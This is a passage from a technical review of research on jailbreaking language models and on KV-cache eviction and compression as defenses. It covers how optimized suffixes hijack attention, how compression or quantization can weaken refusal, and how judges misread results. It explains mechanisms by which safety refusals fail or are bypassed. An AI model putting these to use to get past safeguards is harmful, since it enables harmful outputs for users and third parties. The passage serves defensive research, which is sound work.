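Stronger evidence that optimized suffixes crowd out the request comes from a measure that goes beyond attention weights. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to what the attention layer adds at the last prompt token. Let *y* be the layer's total output there, and let $y_i$ be the part that comes from token *i*, summed over heads. The dominance of a stretch of text *T* is

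$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\right) \cdot y}{y \cdot y}$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to one. Unlike a raw attention weight, the score takes account of the value vectors.

Ben-Tov and colleagues produced 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2 2B. They compared 100 of them with other suffixes, including random words, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak, on 30 harmful requests. The GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output as any other kind. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of it, and from the early layers onward the request contributed almost nothing. The suffixes that worked on the most requests also contributed the most.

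Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested whether this influence causes the jailbreak. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they stopped the chat markers between the user's message and the reply from attending to the suffix, and the attack failed almost every time. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text only occasionally made the attack fail. They judged these results with StrongREJECT's classifier, which grades the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1. They also took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks and copied the attention outputs at the markers from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

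This is good evidence that GCG suffixes suppress the request. However, the suffix influences the chat markers during prefill, before an ordinary eviction policy has deleted anything, and evicting the request afterwards does not undo that influence. It can only leave the model inclined to comply but with less information about the request. The comparison with the handwritten jailbreak suggests that the effect is weaker for attacks without an optimized suffix.

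*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a different mechanism. It measures what the harmful tokens and the jailbreak template each contribute through two groups of attention heads in Llama 3 70B. The harmful tokens had a median contribution near zero in both groups. The template strongly suppressed one group, with a median of about −4, and contributed about +2 through the other. The paper concludes that the template suppresses particular heads without erasing the model's representation of harm. If so, the template would prevent refusal by suppressing those heads, even if the request kept its share of attention. Evicting the request could still remove information the model needs to answer, but there would be less reason to expect the request to rank low in attention.

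### RobustKV

Two later papers describe how RobustKV, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, puts the hypothesis to use. Ni and Lao's account covers the ranking and the eviction. *MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a competing defense, adds a final step. Together they give this procedure:

1. The model reads the whole prompt, and the defense records the attention that each token receives.
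2. The defense ranks the tokens by this attention.
3. It evicts the lowest-ranked share, typically 20%, at every attention head.
4. It recomputes the KV cache without the evicted tokens, and the model writes its reply from the new cache.

If the model reads the shortened prompt afresh in the final step, the traces that ordinary eviction leaves in later tokens disappear, and the defense amounts to using attention to choose which words to delete from the input. Ni and Lao don't mention a second pass. The extra computation seems modest for short prompts. In *MetaDefense*'s tests, adding RobustKV to another defense raised the time per query from 4.64 to 4.99 seconds.

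A ten-token prompt illustrates the ranking. Three tokens belong to the request and score 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The other seven are wrapper text and score 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.17. Evicting the lowest-scoring 20% removes two of the request tokens, leaving the model with the third and the complete wrapper. The model may still guess the rest of the request if the remaining token names its subject, but if that token is a word like "the", the reply is unlikely to be what the attacker wanted. Evicting 30% would remove the whole request, and evicting 40% would also remove one wrapper token.

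The right percentage therefore depends on how long the request is compared with the prompt. If a 15-token request has a 60-token suffix, evicting 20% of the 75 tokens removes 15, just enough to remove the request if all its tokens rank last. With a 300-token wrapper, the policy evicts 63 tokens, so it removes the whole request if all 15 of its tokens rank anywhere in the bottom fifth. With a 15-token wrapper, the policy evicts only 6 tokens, and at least 9 request tokens survive. A harmful request with no wrapper always keeps 80% of its tokens, so the defense depends on the model refusing what is left.

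Ni and Lao call RobustKV effective but give no success rates for it. *MetaDefense* reports some, using its own scoring. On Llama 2 7B with RobustKV, harmful requests without a jailbreak succeeded 0.7% of the time, and three kinds of handwritten jailbreak succeeded between 1.3% and 5.2% of the time. The comparison has no undefended baseline, and Llama 2 refuses most harmful requests without a jailbreak even when RobustKV isn't used, so it's hard to tell from these figures how much RobustKV contributed.

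*MetaDefense* also tested RobustKV against an attacker who can fine-tune the model. The attacker trains Llama 2 on a harmless task, sorting news articles by topic, but makes 10% of the training examples harmful. With RobustKV in place, harmful requests without a jailbreak succeeded 57.7% of the time on the fine-tuned model, and two of the three handwritten jailbreaks succeeded more than 60% of the time. *MetaDefense* attributes this to the fine-tuned model paying so much attention to harmful tokens that they survive eviction.

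RobustKV would fail on a model that no longer refuses, because the attacker doesn't need a wrapper, and without one nothing pushes the request down the ranking. Removing the request would stop even a model with no refusal training from answering it, but RobustKV's protection depends on the attack having to hide the request.

The role-play results are more favorable to RobustKV. *MetaDefense* combined it with RepNoise, a defense applied in training, and repeated the fine-tuning attack. Adding RobustKV cut the success rate of role-play prompts from 25.7% to 5.9%, but the rate for prompts that discourage refusal fell only from 67.6% to 56.6%. The role-play result conflicts with Ni and Lao's suspicion that role-play wrappers keep attention on the request high, at least for the wrapper that *MetaDefense* used.

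### Ordinary compression as an accidental defense

Compression built for efficiency also evicts low-scoring tokens, so it indirectly tests the hypothesis. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Efficiency Meets Safety* on four open models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They used 50 AdvBench requests and several attacks. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. They chose this strict standard because keyword matching produced many false positives under compression.

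They compared SnapKV with KVQuant, which keeps every entry but stores the cache at lower numerical precision, and CAM, which merges entries and has separate safety problems. The results are clearest for ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request and sets it inside a scenario. The table shows the attack's success rate with SnapKV at different cache sizes.

| Entries kept | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
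|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27% | 82% | 90% | 78% |
| 512 | 22% | 82% | 90% | 68% |
| 256 | 2% | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| 128 | 6% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| 64 | 0% | 62% | 48% | 60% |
| 32 | 0% | 32% | 30% | 24% |

At 32 entries, the attack lost more than half of its success on every model. On Vicuna it went from 82% to 32%. But at 256 entries it was back at 78%, and the difference from the uncompressed model is only two requests out of 50. With 128 entries or more, no result for Vicuna, Mistral or Qwen2.5 is over ten points from its uncompressed rate, which is within what chance could produce in a sample this small. Llama 2 is the exception, with strong protection up to 256 entries. (Its uncompressed rate of 27% can't come from 50 single attempts, so that figure deserves some caution.)

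On Vicuna, eviction reduced GCG's success rate only from 86% to 76% with 32 entries and to 80% with 64 or 128. On Llama 2, the rate fell from 54% to 16%, 30% and 32% at the same three sizes. The Vicuna result fits the hypothesis poorly. If GCG suffixes suppress the request more than other wrappers do, eviction should reduce GCG's success the most, but on Vicuna it reduced ReNeLLM's more. One possible reason is that GCG prompts are short, so 32 entries cover a larger share of them.

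For attacks that encode the request, Ma and colleagues set the cache size as a share of the prompt. Averaged over the four models, attacks using a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, succeeded 67.5% of the time without compression. When SnapKV kept 50%, 30% and 10% of the cache entries, the average fell to 57.5%, 38.5% and 23.5%. The average success rate of another cipher-style attack fell from 57.5% to 47%, 22% and 10%. Llama 2 was again an exception, with the Caesar cipher succeeding 42% of the time without compression and 40% of the time with a tenth of the entries.

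SnapKV gave no protection against in-context attacks. Mistral's attack success rate was 80% without compression and between 84% and 88% with it, at every cache size from 128 to 1,024. Vicuna's stayed at 50%, and the two other models' rates were at or near zero throughout. This may be because the request usually comes last in these attacks, and SnapKV always keeps the end of the prompt. Hu and colleagues found attention slipping in many-shot jailbreaking too, but SnapKV keeps any request inside its protected window, however little attention the request receives.

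A result for ordinary harmful requests fits this explanation. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5 3B on 200 harmful requests without a jailbreak, each placed after about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler. SnapKV kept about 30% of the entries, with a protected window of 64 tokens. Compression barely changed the refusal rate, which was 98.0% in both cases by keyword matching and differed by half a point (99.5% against 99.0%) by HarmBench's classifier. The request was at the end of the prompt, where SnapKV had little or no chance to evict it.

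### Why attacks fail at tiny cache sizes

Ma and colleagues' main explanation, which they call "malicious semantic eviction", is that a GCG suffix or a ReNeLLM template draws attention away from the harmful request, so SnapKV ranks the request as unimportant and evicts it. This is the RobustKV hypothesis applied to SnapKV, which was not designed for safety.

Ma and colleagues give only weak direct evidence that the suffix draws attention away from the request and that SnapKV then evicts it. They show attention moving from the request to the suffix as the search proceeds, but only in one example. They also plot Llama 2's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts in two dimensions. The two groups are separate with the full cache, but with SnapKV the harmful prompts lie close to the harmless ones. Evicting the request would produce that pattern, but any other damage that makes harmful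 prompts harder for the model to recognize would too, and such damage could also weaken refusal. Ma and colleagues do not report how many of the request's tokens SnapKV evicted, which would have been the natural check.

Another possible explanation is that a tiny cache leaves the model too impaired to answer. The judge counted only complete answers as successes, so a confused or vague reply scored as a failed attack. Caches this small severely reduce performance on other tasks, as the school mathematics results with PyramidKV showed. Cipher attacks should be especially sensitive to this damage because the model must decode the request before answering.

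Attacks can fail even when no tokens are evicted. KVQuant keeps every token in the cache, but at four bits per number it reduced ReNeLLM's success on Qwen2.5 from 78% to 0%, and the Caesar cipher's from 92% to 6%. Malicious semantic eviction therefore cannot be the cause. At eight bits, the success rates were 76% and 92%, which suggests that four-bit precision had damaged the model. Four bits affected Vicuna and Mistral much less, and ReNeLLM remained almost as successful on them as without KVQuant.

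Small changes to the model can also make GCG suffixes fail, because the attack optimizes them against one exact version. On Llama 2, four-bit KVQuant, which evicts no tokens, reduced GCG's success rate from 54% to 36%, nearly as far as SnapKV did with 128 entries (32%). Ma and colleagues call this problem "gradient mismatch", since the attacker optimized the suffix without compression. Much of the protection on Llama 2 could therefore come from disrupting the suffix rather than from evicting the request.

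A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations by evicting only the request's tokens in one run and an equal number of random wrapper tokens in another, so that the cache size is the same in both. If the hypothesis is right, evicting the request's tokens should stop far more attacks. Testing harmless questions in similar wrappers would show whether the model can still answer anything at all.

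### Cache size and the conflicting reports

According to Ni and Lao, the RobustKV paper found that SnapKV at typical compression rates barely changes the success of GCG or AutoDAN-style attacks. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who describe compression as a robust accidental defense against attacks including GCG.

Ni and Lao do not define "typical", but developers usually test SnapKV at cache sizes where the model still works well. Feng and colleagues, for example, tested it on LongBench with 40%, 60% and 80% of the full cache. In one test, SnapKV averaged 47.65 with 60% of the cache, compared with 49.20 with all of it. Ma and colleagues saw the largest drops in attack success at much smaller sizes, 32 entries or 10% of the prompt.

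Cache size explains much of the disagreement. On Vicuna, GCG's success fell by only six points with 64 or 128 entries, which matches the earlier report. Similarly, ReNeLLM's success on Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 fell sharply with 32 entries but changed little with 128 or more. For the two cipher attacks, keeping half the entries reduced average success by about ten points, compared with more than 40 points when SnapKV kept a tenth.

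Llama 2 fits this pattern less well, since GCG lost 22 points there with 128 cache entries. Part of the reason may be that 128 entries hold a smaller share of Llama 2's prompts. Ma and colleagues gave Llama 2 a system prompt of about 75 words, while Vicuna's had fewer than 25. A GCG prompt for Vicuna might almost fit into 128 entries, so SnapKV would evict very little, but it has to evict more on Llama 2. Ma and colleagues don't give the prompt lengths, so their entry counts can't be converted into retention rates. Some attacks also remain fragile at moderate retention rates. Requests in Morse code succeeded on Vicuna 54% of the time without compression and 20% of the time with half the entries.

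The choice of judge could account for some of the remaining difference. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also tested a policy that kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache. Refusals fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by keyword matching, but rose from 99.0% to 99.5% when measured by HarmBench's classifier. A human annotator reviewed 56 replies on which the two judges disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies declined to help without using a stock refusal phrase, so keyword matching would have counted them as successful attacks.

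The same error could make an eviction defense look useless, since a keyword judge also counts irrelevant replies as successes. Ni and Lao used keyword matching in their own experiments, and they do not name the judge used for the earlier finding on SnapKV. The same replies could receive a low success rate from Ma and colleagues' strict judge and an unchanged rate from a keyword judge.

However, cache size cannot explain the reported success of RobustKV, which keeps about 80% of the prompt, far more than SnapKV kept when it stopped most attacks. If RobustKV works, its advantage must come from which tokens it evicts and how completely it removes them. SnapKV keeps the end of the prompt, where a GCG suffix sits, and its pooling can keep a low-scoring request token next to a high-scoring wrapper token. It may also evict a token from some heads and keep it in others. Recomputing the cache, as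 *MetaDefense* describes, would remove a token from every head and erase its traces from later entries. Running SnapKV and RobustKV on the same prompts at 80% retention, each with and without recomputation, would show how much of the difference comes from ranking and how much from recomputation.

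## When forgetting weakens refusal

A harmful request contains both the instructions for what to write and the main cues that trigger a refusal. RobustKV relies on evicting the instructions, but this may also remove those cues.

Losing the refusal does harm only if the model can still give a harmful answer. Suppose two tokens in a ten-token request make it recognizably dangerous. If a policy evicts only those two, the other eight may look like an ordinary task, and the answer may be ordinary too. The risk arises when the model no longer recognizes the request as harmful but can still infer what the user wanted, either from the remaining tokens or from traces of the evicted ones.

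### Attack success under FastKV

In June 2026, Ni and Lao reported that compression alone can make a jailbreak more successful. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B with AdvPrompter, which trains a second language model to write fluent jailbreak prompts, and compared the full cache with FastKV at a 25% retention rate. They ran each test with ten random seeds and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrase.

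FastKV raised mean attack success from 0.440 to 0.506 when Llama 3.1 8B also served as the attacking model, and from 0.299 to 0.632 when Mistral NeMo wrote the prompts. With Mistral NeMo, the results with and without FastKV barely overlapped. FastKV turned a net 12% or so of failed attacks into successes with Llama as the attacker, and nearly half with Mistral NeMo.

Ni and Lao call their main explanation "refusal-evidence dilution". They accept RobustKV's premise that the wrapper pushes the request's tokens down the ranking, but draw the opposite conclusion, that once FastKV drops those tokens, the later layers have too little evidence of harm to trigger a refusal. They think the larger rise with Mistral NeMo supports this explanation, because they expect prompts that transfer between models to spread their harmful content over more positions. But they did not measure that spread or check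 which tokens FastKV dropped.

The paper's own remedy, AnchorKV, also fits the explanation poorly. It lowers the rank of tokens that look harmful, so FastKV drops more of them, yet attack success falls. If losing harmful tokens were enough to weaken refusal, attack success should have risen. Perhaps losing part of a request weakens refusal, while losing nearly all of it also prevents a harmful answer.

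FastKV is a severe test because it drops most prompt tokens at layer 15 of Llama's 32, so the upper half of the model computes even the first word of the reply without them. SnapKV normally takes effect only after the model has computed that word. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that refusal is sensitive to changes at this depth. It transplanted weights from safety-trained models into counterparts without safety training, and found that the weights responsible for refusal were concentrated in the middle layers.

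Jailbreak prompts are also much shorter than the documents FastKV was built for. In a 60-token prompt, a retention rate of 25% lets 15 tokens through. FastKV's usual settings reserve eight of those for the end of the prompt, which leaves seven for the rest.

### What the cache keeps after eviction

Eviction after prefill leaves traces of the evicted tokens in the entries of later ones. To state this exactly, divide a prompt *x* into an opening part *p*, a span *e* to remove, and the rest, *s*. Deleting the entries for *e* gives a different cache from reading the shortened prompt afresh:

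$$\underbrace{\text{KV}_p(x) \oplus \text{KV}_s(x)}_{\text{after eviction}} \;\neq\; \underbrace{\text{KV}_p(x) \oplus \text{KV}_s(p \oplus s)}_{\text{after recomputation}}$$

Here ⊕ joins two stretches of text or cache, and $\text{KV}_s(x)$ stands for the cache entries for *s* when the model has read all of *x*.

The difference can change what the model does. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B a task that required choosing a software tool, and added a file telling it to choose a particular wrong one. After they deleted the file's cache entries, the model still failed in 72 of 100 cases, including 53 in which it chose the tool the file had named. Recomputing the cache entries for the first 15% of the text after the file reduced the failures only to 58.

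Answers to ordinary questions were less sensitive to cache deletion. After a misleading passage was deleted from its cache, Llama 3.1 8B answered 63% to 79% of questions correctly on three datasets, compared with 100% after full recomputation.

The most extreme result came from a synthetic test in which the prompt gave two random numbers under the same label. The researchers deleted the first and asked for the number. Llama scored between 0% and 3% after deletion and 100% after recomputation. In the failures they inspected, the model often gave the correct number together with unrelated ones. The low scores therefore don't show that the deleted number kept coming back, because the mismatched cache had also disrupted the model's output.

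KVEraser replaces the deleted entries with new ones that a small trained component generates to counteract the traces. It reduced failures in the tool task to 14, and in all 14 the model still chose the attacker's tool.

In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) located some of these traces. One prompt contained a rule that an order may be cancelled only while its status is "pending", followed by the order's status. Changing the status to "shipped" should change the decision. Li scored each edited cache on a scale from 0 (the model decided as it had for the old status) to 1 (it decided as it would after reading the new one). Replacing only the cache entries for the status scored −0.028 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is effectively no change. Recomputing everything after the status scored 1.0.

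The model had evidently computed a conclusion during prefill and stored it on later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. In tests on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, transplanting the entries of the eight most influential later tokens recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision, while eight random ones recovered at most 0.035. To check that these tokens held a conclusion rather than just a copy of the status, Li kept the status fixed and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. The later tokens carried the whole reversal. The main exception was step-by-step reasoning, in which the model attended to the status again, so replacing the status's own entries was enough.

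If refusal works the same way, a model's judgment that a request is harmful could remain after the request is evicted, and the model might still refuse. But if a wrapper has led the model to judge that it should comply, that judgment could remain too, along with enough information about the request to answer it.

Timing also matters for FastKV. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, the conclusion appeared on later tokens at 31–39% of the model's depth, and the answer became fixed on the decision token at 73–77%. FastKV drops tokens between those two depths, so it could discard a line break that already carries the judgment "refuse" before the model acts on it. FastKV may often keep such tokens because they attract attention, but Li did not test refusals or FastKV.

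Information that survives eviction can also be useful. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize each stretch of their reasoning and then evict the original text. When the researchers recomputed the summaries' cache entries without that text, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell by 15 percentage points, even though the summaries' wording was unchanged.

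In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found that an untrusted input can be optimized to keep influencing a model after its removal, and that recomputing the cache without the input removes the effect. But in a jailbreak defense, recomputing the cache also erases any judgment that the request was harmful, so the model must decide again from the remaining text.

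### Merging in the first layers

Ma and colleagues found that merging tokens can weaken refusal of in-context attacks more than evicting them, even though merging keeps an approximation of every token. They tested CAM, which adds the value vectors of some discarded tokens to those of tokens it keeps. With a full cache, Llama 2 resisted all of these attacks. With CAM, attack success rose to 20% with 128 cache entries and 34% with 512. On Vicuna, which is built on Llama, it rose from 50% to 72% with 512 entries. On Mistral and Qwen2.5, it changed by no more than four points. SnapKV, an eviction method, left attack success on Llama 2 at 0%, so shrinking the cache did not by itself cause the failure.

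To find where refusal began to weaken, Ma and colleagues turned on merging in selected layers of Llama 2. Merging in layer 0 alone produced 6% attack success. Adding layer 1 raised it to 34%, as high as with merging in every layer, even though layer 1 merged far less often.

They propose the following chain of causes:

1. In the first layers of Llama 2, CAM adds the values of many tokens to a few others. The resulting vectors are large and mix unrelated content.
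2. Attention heads in these layers concentrate on the merged tokens.
3. In deeper layers, attention becomes more spread out than normal, and the model no longer separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The evidence for the last step uses the refusal direction, which earlier work by Arditi and colleagues identified as a line in the model's internal space along which harmful and harmless prompts separate. It is the difference between two averages:

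$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $\bar{h}$ is the model's average internal vector over a set of prompts. A prompt whose vector points along *r* tends to produce a refusal. With CAM, the vectors of in-context attacks moved away from *r* and overlapped with those of harmless prompts. The layer tests are good evidence that the problem starts in the first two layers. The evidence for the later steps is weaker, because Ma and colleagues observed the changes in attention and in the refusal direction but didn't show that either caused the failures.

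Their fix, Safe-CAM, makes each head less likely to merge the more it has merged already. If CAM would merge a token with probability $P_{\text{base}}$, Safe-CAM uses

$$P = P_{\text{base}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \eta \cdot \text{count}}$$

where *count* is the number of merges the head has made and η is 0.1. After 10 merges the probability is half its original value, and after 90 it is a tenth. The rule therefore restrains the busy early layers most. It brought Llama 2's attack success back to 0% without using more memory.

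Safe-CAM also repaired much more than refusal. The table shows Llama 2's scores on three long-document tasks with a cache of 1,024 entries.

| Task | Full cache | CAM | Safe-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document (Qasper) | 20.18 | 0.88 | 18.92 |
| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 31.25 | 2.00 | 26.23 |
| Summaries (GovReport) | 25.39 | 3.39 | 19.88 |

Plain CAM had almost destroyed Llama 2's ability to use a long document, so the model's loss of refusal looks like one symptom of general damage. Mistral lost much less on the same tasks and showed no clear loss of refusal. General damage might also explain why attack success was lower with 128 entries than with 512, since a badly damaged model can't write the complete harmful answer that the judge required. Safe-CAM works by merging less, so its success may only confirm that Llama 2 tolerates losing tokens better than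 having them merged.

Refusal can weaken even when the cache keeps every token separate. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) stored the caches of eleven models at reduced numerical precision. At four bits per number, Mistral 7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Refusal began to collapse at six bits in Qwen2.5 7B but only at two bits in Gemma 2 9B. The WildGuard classifier judged the replies, and human reviewers checked a sample of its decisions.

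### Refusals that keyword matching misses

Any claim that compression weakens refusal depends on how researchers identify refusals. In the September 2026 study by Chen, Zhou and colleagues, keyword matching recorded a fall in refusals from 98.0% to 80.5% when Qwen2.5 3B kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of its cache, but the rate measured by HarmBench's classifier stayed near 99%. Each prompt consisted of safety instructions, filler and a harmful request without a jailbreak. The model answered from the full and reduced caches after a single prefill and always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain differences between the two replies.

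The rate also did not decline when a second language model acted as judge, going from 95.0% before eviction to 95.5% after. The model's general capability did not decline either, at least as measured by 100 mathematics questions, on which it scored 50% both times.

The human annotator sided with the classifier on most of the 56 disputed replies. A second annotator labelled 30 of them and agreed with the first on 28. But nobody reviewed the replies on which the automatic judges agreed, so this check would not have caught errors the judges shared.

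Chen, Zhou and colleagues then varied the conditions. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell after eviction. A negative number means that it rose. Unless otherwise noted, the model is Qwen2.5 3B at its normal precision.

| Condition | Fall by keywords | Fall by classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 2,048 filler tokens | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| 512 filler tokens | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| No filler | 0.0 | −0.5 |
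| No safety instructions | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| SnapKV | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Model weights at four bits | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B at four bits | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B at four bits | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Official HarmBench requests | 4.5 | 4.5 |

On Llama 3.2 3B, keyword matching showed refusals falling from 96% before eviction to 39% after, while the classifier showed 100% both times. This disagreement was small on Qwen2.5 7B, and it disappeared without filler and with SnapKV.

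The gap was slightly larger without the safety instructions, so losing them was not the cause. Protecting the first 64 tokens instead of the first four raised the keyword rate from 80.5% to 87.5%, and protecting 128 brought no further gain. Early tokens therefore seem to influence how the model phrases a refusal.

Both judges measured the same decline only on the official HarmBench requests. By the classifier's count, refusals fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, or nine requests out of 200. The decline may be real, but the statistical evidence is modest (*p* = 0.035). If eviction had no effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one result this strong about a quarter of the time.

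These experiments also provide little evidence about what happens when a policy evicts the harmful request. In the main test, the request came at the end of the prompt, inside the protected 30%, so the policy removed filler and early instructions. The classifier detects harmful answers, so it presumably counts a confused reply as a refusal.

### How much of the FastKV increase is real

Ni and Lao measured their increases of 6.6 percentage points (with Llama as the attacker) and 33.3 points (with Mistral NeMo) by keyword matching alone, which Ma and colleagues rejected as unreliable under compression. Keyword matching alone produced an apparent change of 17.5 points on Qwen2.5 3B and 57 points on Llama 3.2 3B, so an artifact could be large enough to explain both of Ni and Lao's increases.

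Their description of the replies adds to the doubt, because it implies that measured attack success can rise when the model writes irrelevant text. Besides refusal-evidence dilution, they report "template-mode regression", in which the compressed model falls back on stock safety text unrelated to the question. Such a reply might list mental-health resources, and keyword matching would count it as a successful attack if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. When they set AnchorKV's penalty extremely high, measured attack success rose to 0.78, above the 0.68 of plain FastKV with the same seed. They attribute that rise to template-mode regression.

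There are also reasons to think some of the increase is real. The keyword artifact disappeared in short prompts and under SnapKV, and Ni and Lao used short jailbreak prompts with FastKV, which also ranks tokens by attention. But FastKV drops tokens partway through prefill, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested nothing comparable, so the size of the artifact in their tests is a poor guide to its size in Ni and Lao's.

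With ten seeds, the large increase with Mistral NeMo is unlikely to be random variation, but repeated runs can't correct for a judge that makes the same mistake every time. An increase is plausible, but its size is unknown. An easy way to find out would be to run HarmBench's classifier on the replies and, ideally, have a person check those where it disagrees with the original judge.

### Enough to answer, too little to refuse

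The conflicting results may depend on two thresholds, the amount of information about a request that the model needs to recognize it as harmful and the amount it needs to answer it. If recognition takes more information than answering, there is a range in which the model can answer but doesn't refuse. Forgetting does harm when it leaves the model in that range, and helps when it leaves the model with too little information to answer. If answering takes more, the range doesn't exist, and forgetting should be safe at any strength.

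Which case applies probably depends on the request. If a common task has one alarming detail, dropping that detail may make the request look innocent while leaving it answerable. A request that depends on an exact name or quantity may become useless once that token is dropped. Wrapper text can also shift the thresholds by repeating the subject of the request or by making refusal less likely to begin with.

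When a defense drops tokens should also matter. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Eviction after prefill comes too late to change the first of those tokens, so it should usually preserve a refusal that the model was about to give, and it should also preserve an opening word of agreement. FastKV's selection and full recomputation both take effect before the reply begins, so they can turn a refusal into agreement or agreement into a refusal. For a defense that recomputes the cache, like the version of RobustKV in *MetaDefense*, removing half of a request could therefore be worse than removing none of it.

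If the range exists, attack success should rise and then fall as a policy removes more of the request. The available data barely show this curve. When SnapKV kept half the cache entries, the Caesar cipher's success on Llama 2 rose from 42% to 50%, then fell back at smaller cache sizes. That rise is only four requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. AnchorKV's results fit the falling part of the curve, but they rely on keyword matching. None of these studies varied the share of the request removed while holding the number of evicted tokens fixed, so the two thresholds remain a hypothesis.

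## Choosing tokens by signals other than attention rank

RobustKV finds the request by its low attention rank, which works only if the wrapper text draws attention away from the request. Five other defenses use different signals: a safety filter's verdict, the gradient of a loss, the sharpness of the attention weights, a token's distance from a safety instruction, and the direction of its key vector. Erase-and-check and Token Highlighter try to remove the wrapper text so that a filter or the model processes the request without it. SafePTR and AnchorKV try to remove the harmful content itself. Attention Sharpening deletes nothing and tries to correct the imbalance in attention between the wrapper text and the harmful content.

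### Deleting text until a filter recognizes the request

Erase-and-check, the oldest of the five, dates from 2023 and doesn't rank tokens at all. It rejects a prompt if a safety filter flags any of its shortened versions. For a request *P* from a test set and any added text *a* of at most *d* tokens, Kumar and colleagues proved that

$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\text{EC}(P + a)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[F(P)\right]$$

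Here *F*(*P*) is 1 if the filter flags the request and 0 otherwise, EC is defined the same way for the whole procedure, and $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over the test set. One of the shortened versions is always *P* itself, so the procedure catches at least as many disguised requests as the filter catches plain ones.

This makes the guarantee easy to calculate, because it doesn't require running an attack. The guaranteed 92% with Llama 2 is the share of AdvBench's 520 plain requests that the filter recognized. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, recognized all 120 requests in its test set. The same percentages hold against every possible addition of up to *d* tokens.

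The guarantee covers only additions to the request. If the attacker rewords the request or uses a wrapper longer than *d*, the original is not among the shortened versions, so the theorem doesn't apply. The figure also needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a filter that called every prompt harmful would score perfectly.

A suffix takes the fewest checks and scattered tokens take the most. A single block anywhere in a prompt of *n* tokens takes roughly *n* × *d* checks, and for *k* separate blocks the number grows as (*nd*)^*k*. If the missing tokens can be scattered, a 20-token prompt has 211 versions with up to two tokens missing, counting the original, and 60,460 with up to six missing. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on scattered tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt with a maximum of two tokens, 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six. With Llama 2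 as the filter, they tested maximums only up to three tokens.

False alarms also become more likely as the number of checks grows. If the filter wrongly flags each version of a harmless prompt with an independent probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% for 20 checks and 63% for 1,000. In practice, the shortened versions resemble one another, so the errors are not independent and the chance grows more slowly. Llama 2 labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly when the procedure deleted up to 30 tokens from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when the deleted block could be anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT stayed above 98%, probably because its training set included shortened versions of safe prompts.

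Kumar and colleagues also tried faster variants that give up the guarantee. They adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter, and with 20-token suffixes the filter alone missed every harmful prompt. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions raised detection above 90%, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another variant deletes one token at a time, choosing the one whose removal gives the prompt the highest harmfulness score from the filter. After nine rounds it detected over 94% of the attacks and mislabelled fewer than 4% of safe prompts. Like the later defenses, this variant uses a signal to choose which tokens to drop instead of trying every option.

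### Weakening the tokens that favor agreement

Token Highlighter, which Hu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, takes its signal from the protected model. Many successful jailbreaks make the model open its reply with a phrase of agreement. The defense therefore fixes one such sentence, *y*, and measures how unlikely the model is to produce it after a prompt with embeddings *x*:

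$$\text{affirmation loss} = -\log P(y \mid x)$$

A low loss means that the model is inclined to comply. The influence of token *i* is the length of the gradient with respect to its embedding, which is a measure of how strongly a small change in that embedding could alter the loss:

$$\text{influence}_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \right\rVert_2$$

The defense picks the share α of tokens with the greatest influence and shrinks their embeddings by a factor β, leaving the others alone:

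$$x'_i = \begin{cases} \beta\, x_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is among the top } \alpha n \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model then answers from *x′*. Hu and colleagues set α to 0.25, and β to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for Llama 2. With these settings, ten embeddings in a 40-token prompt on Vicuna shrink to 30% of their length and keep their direction.

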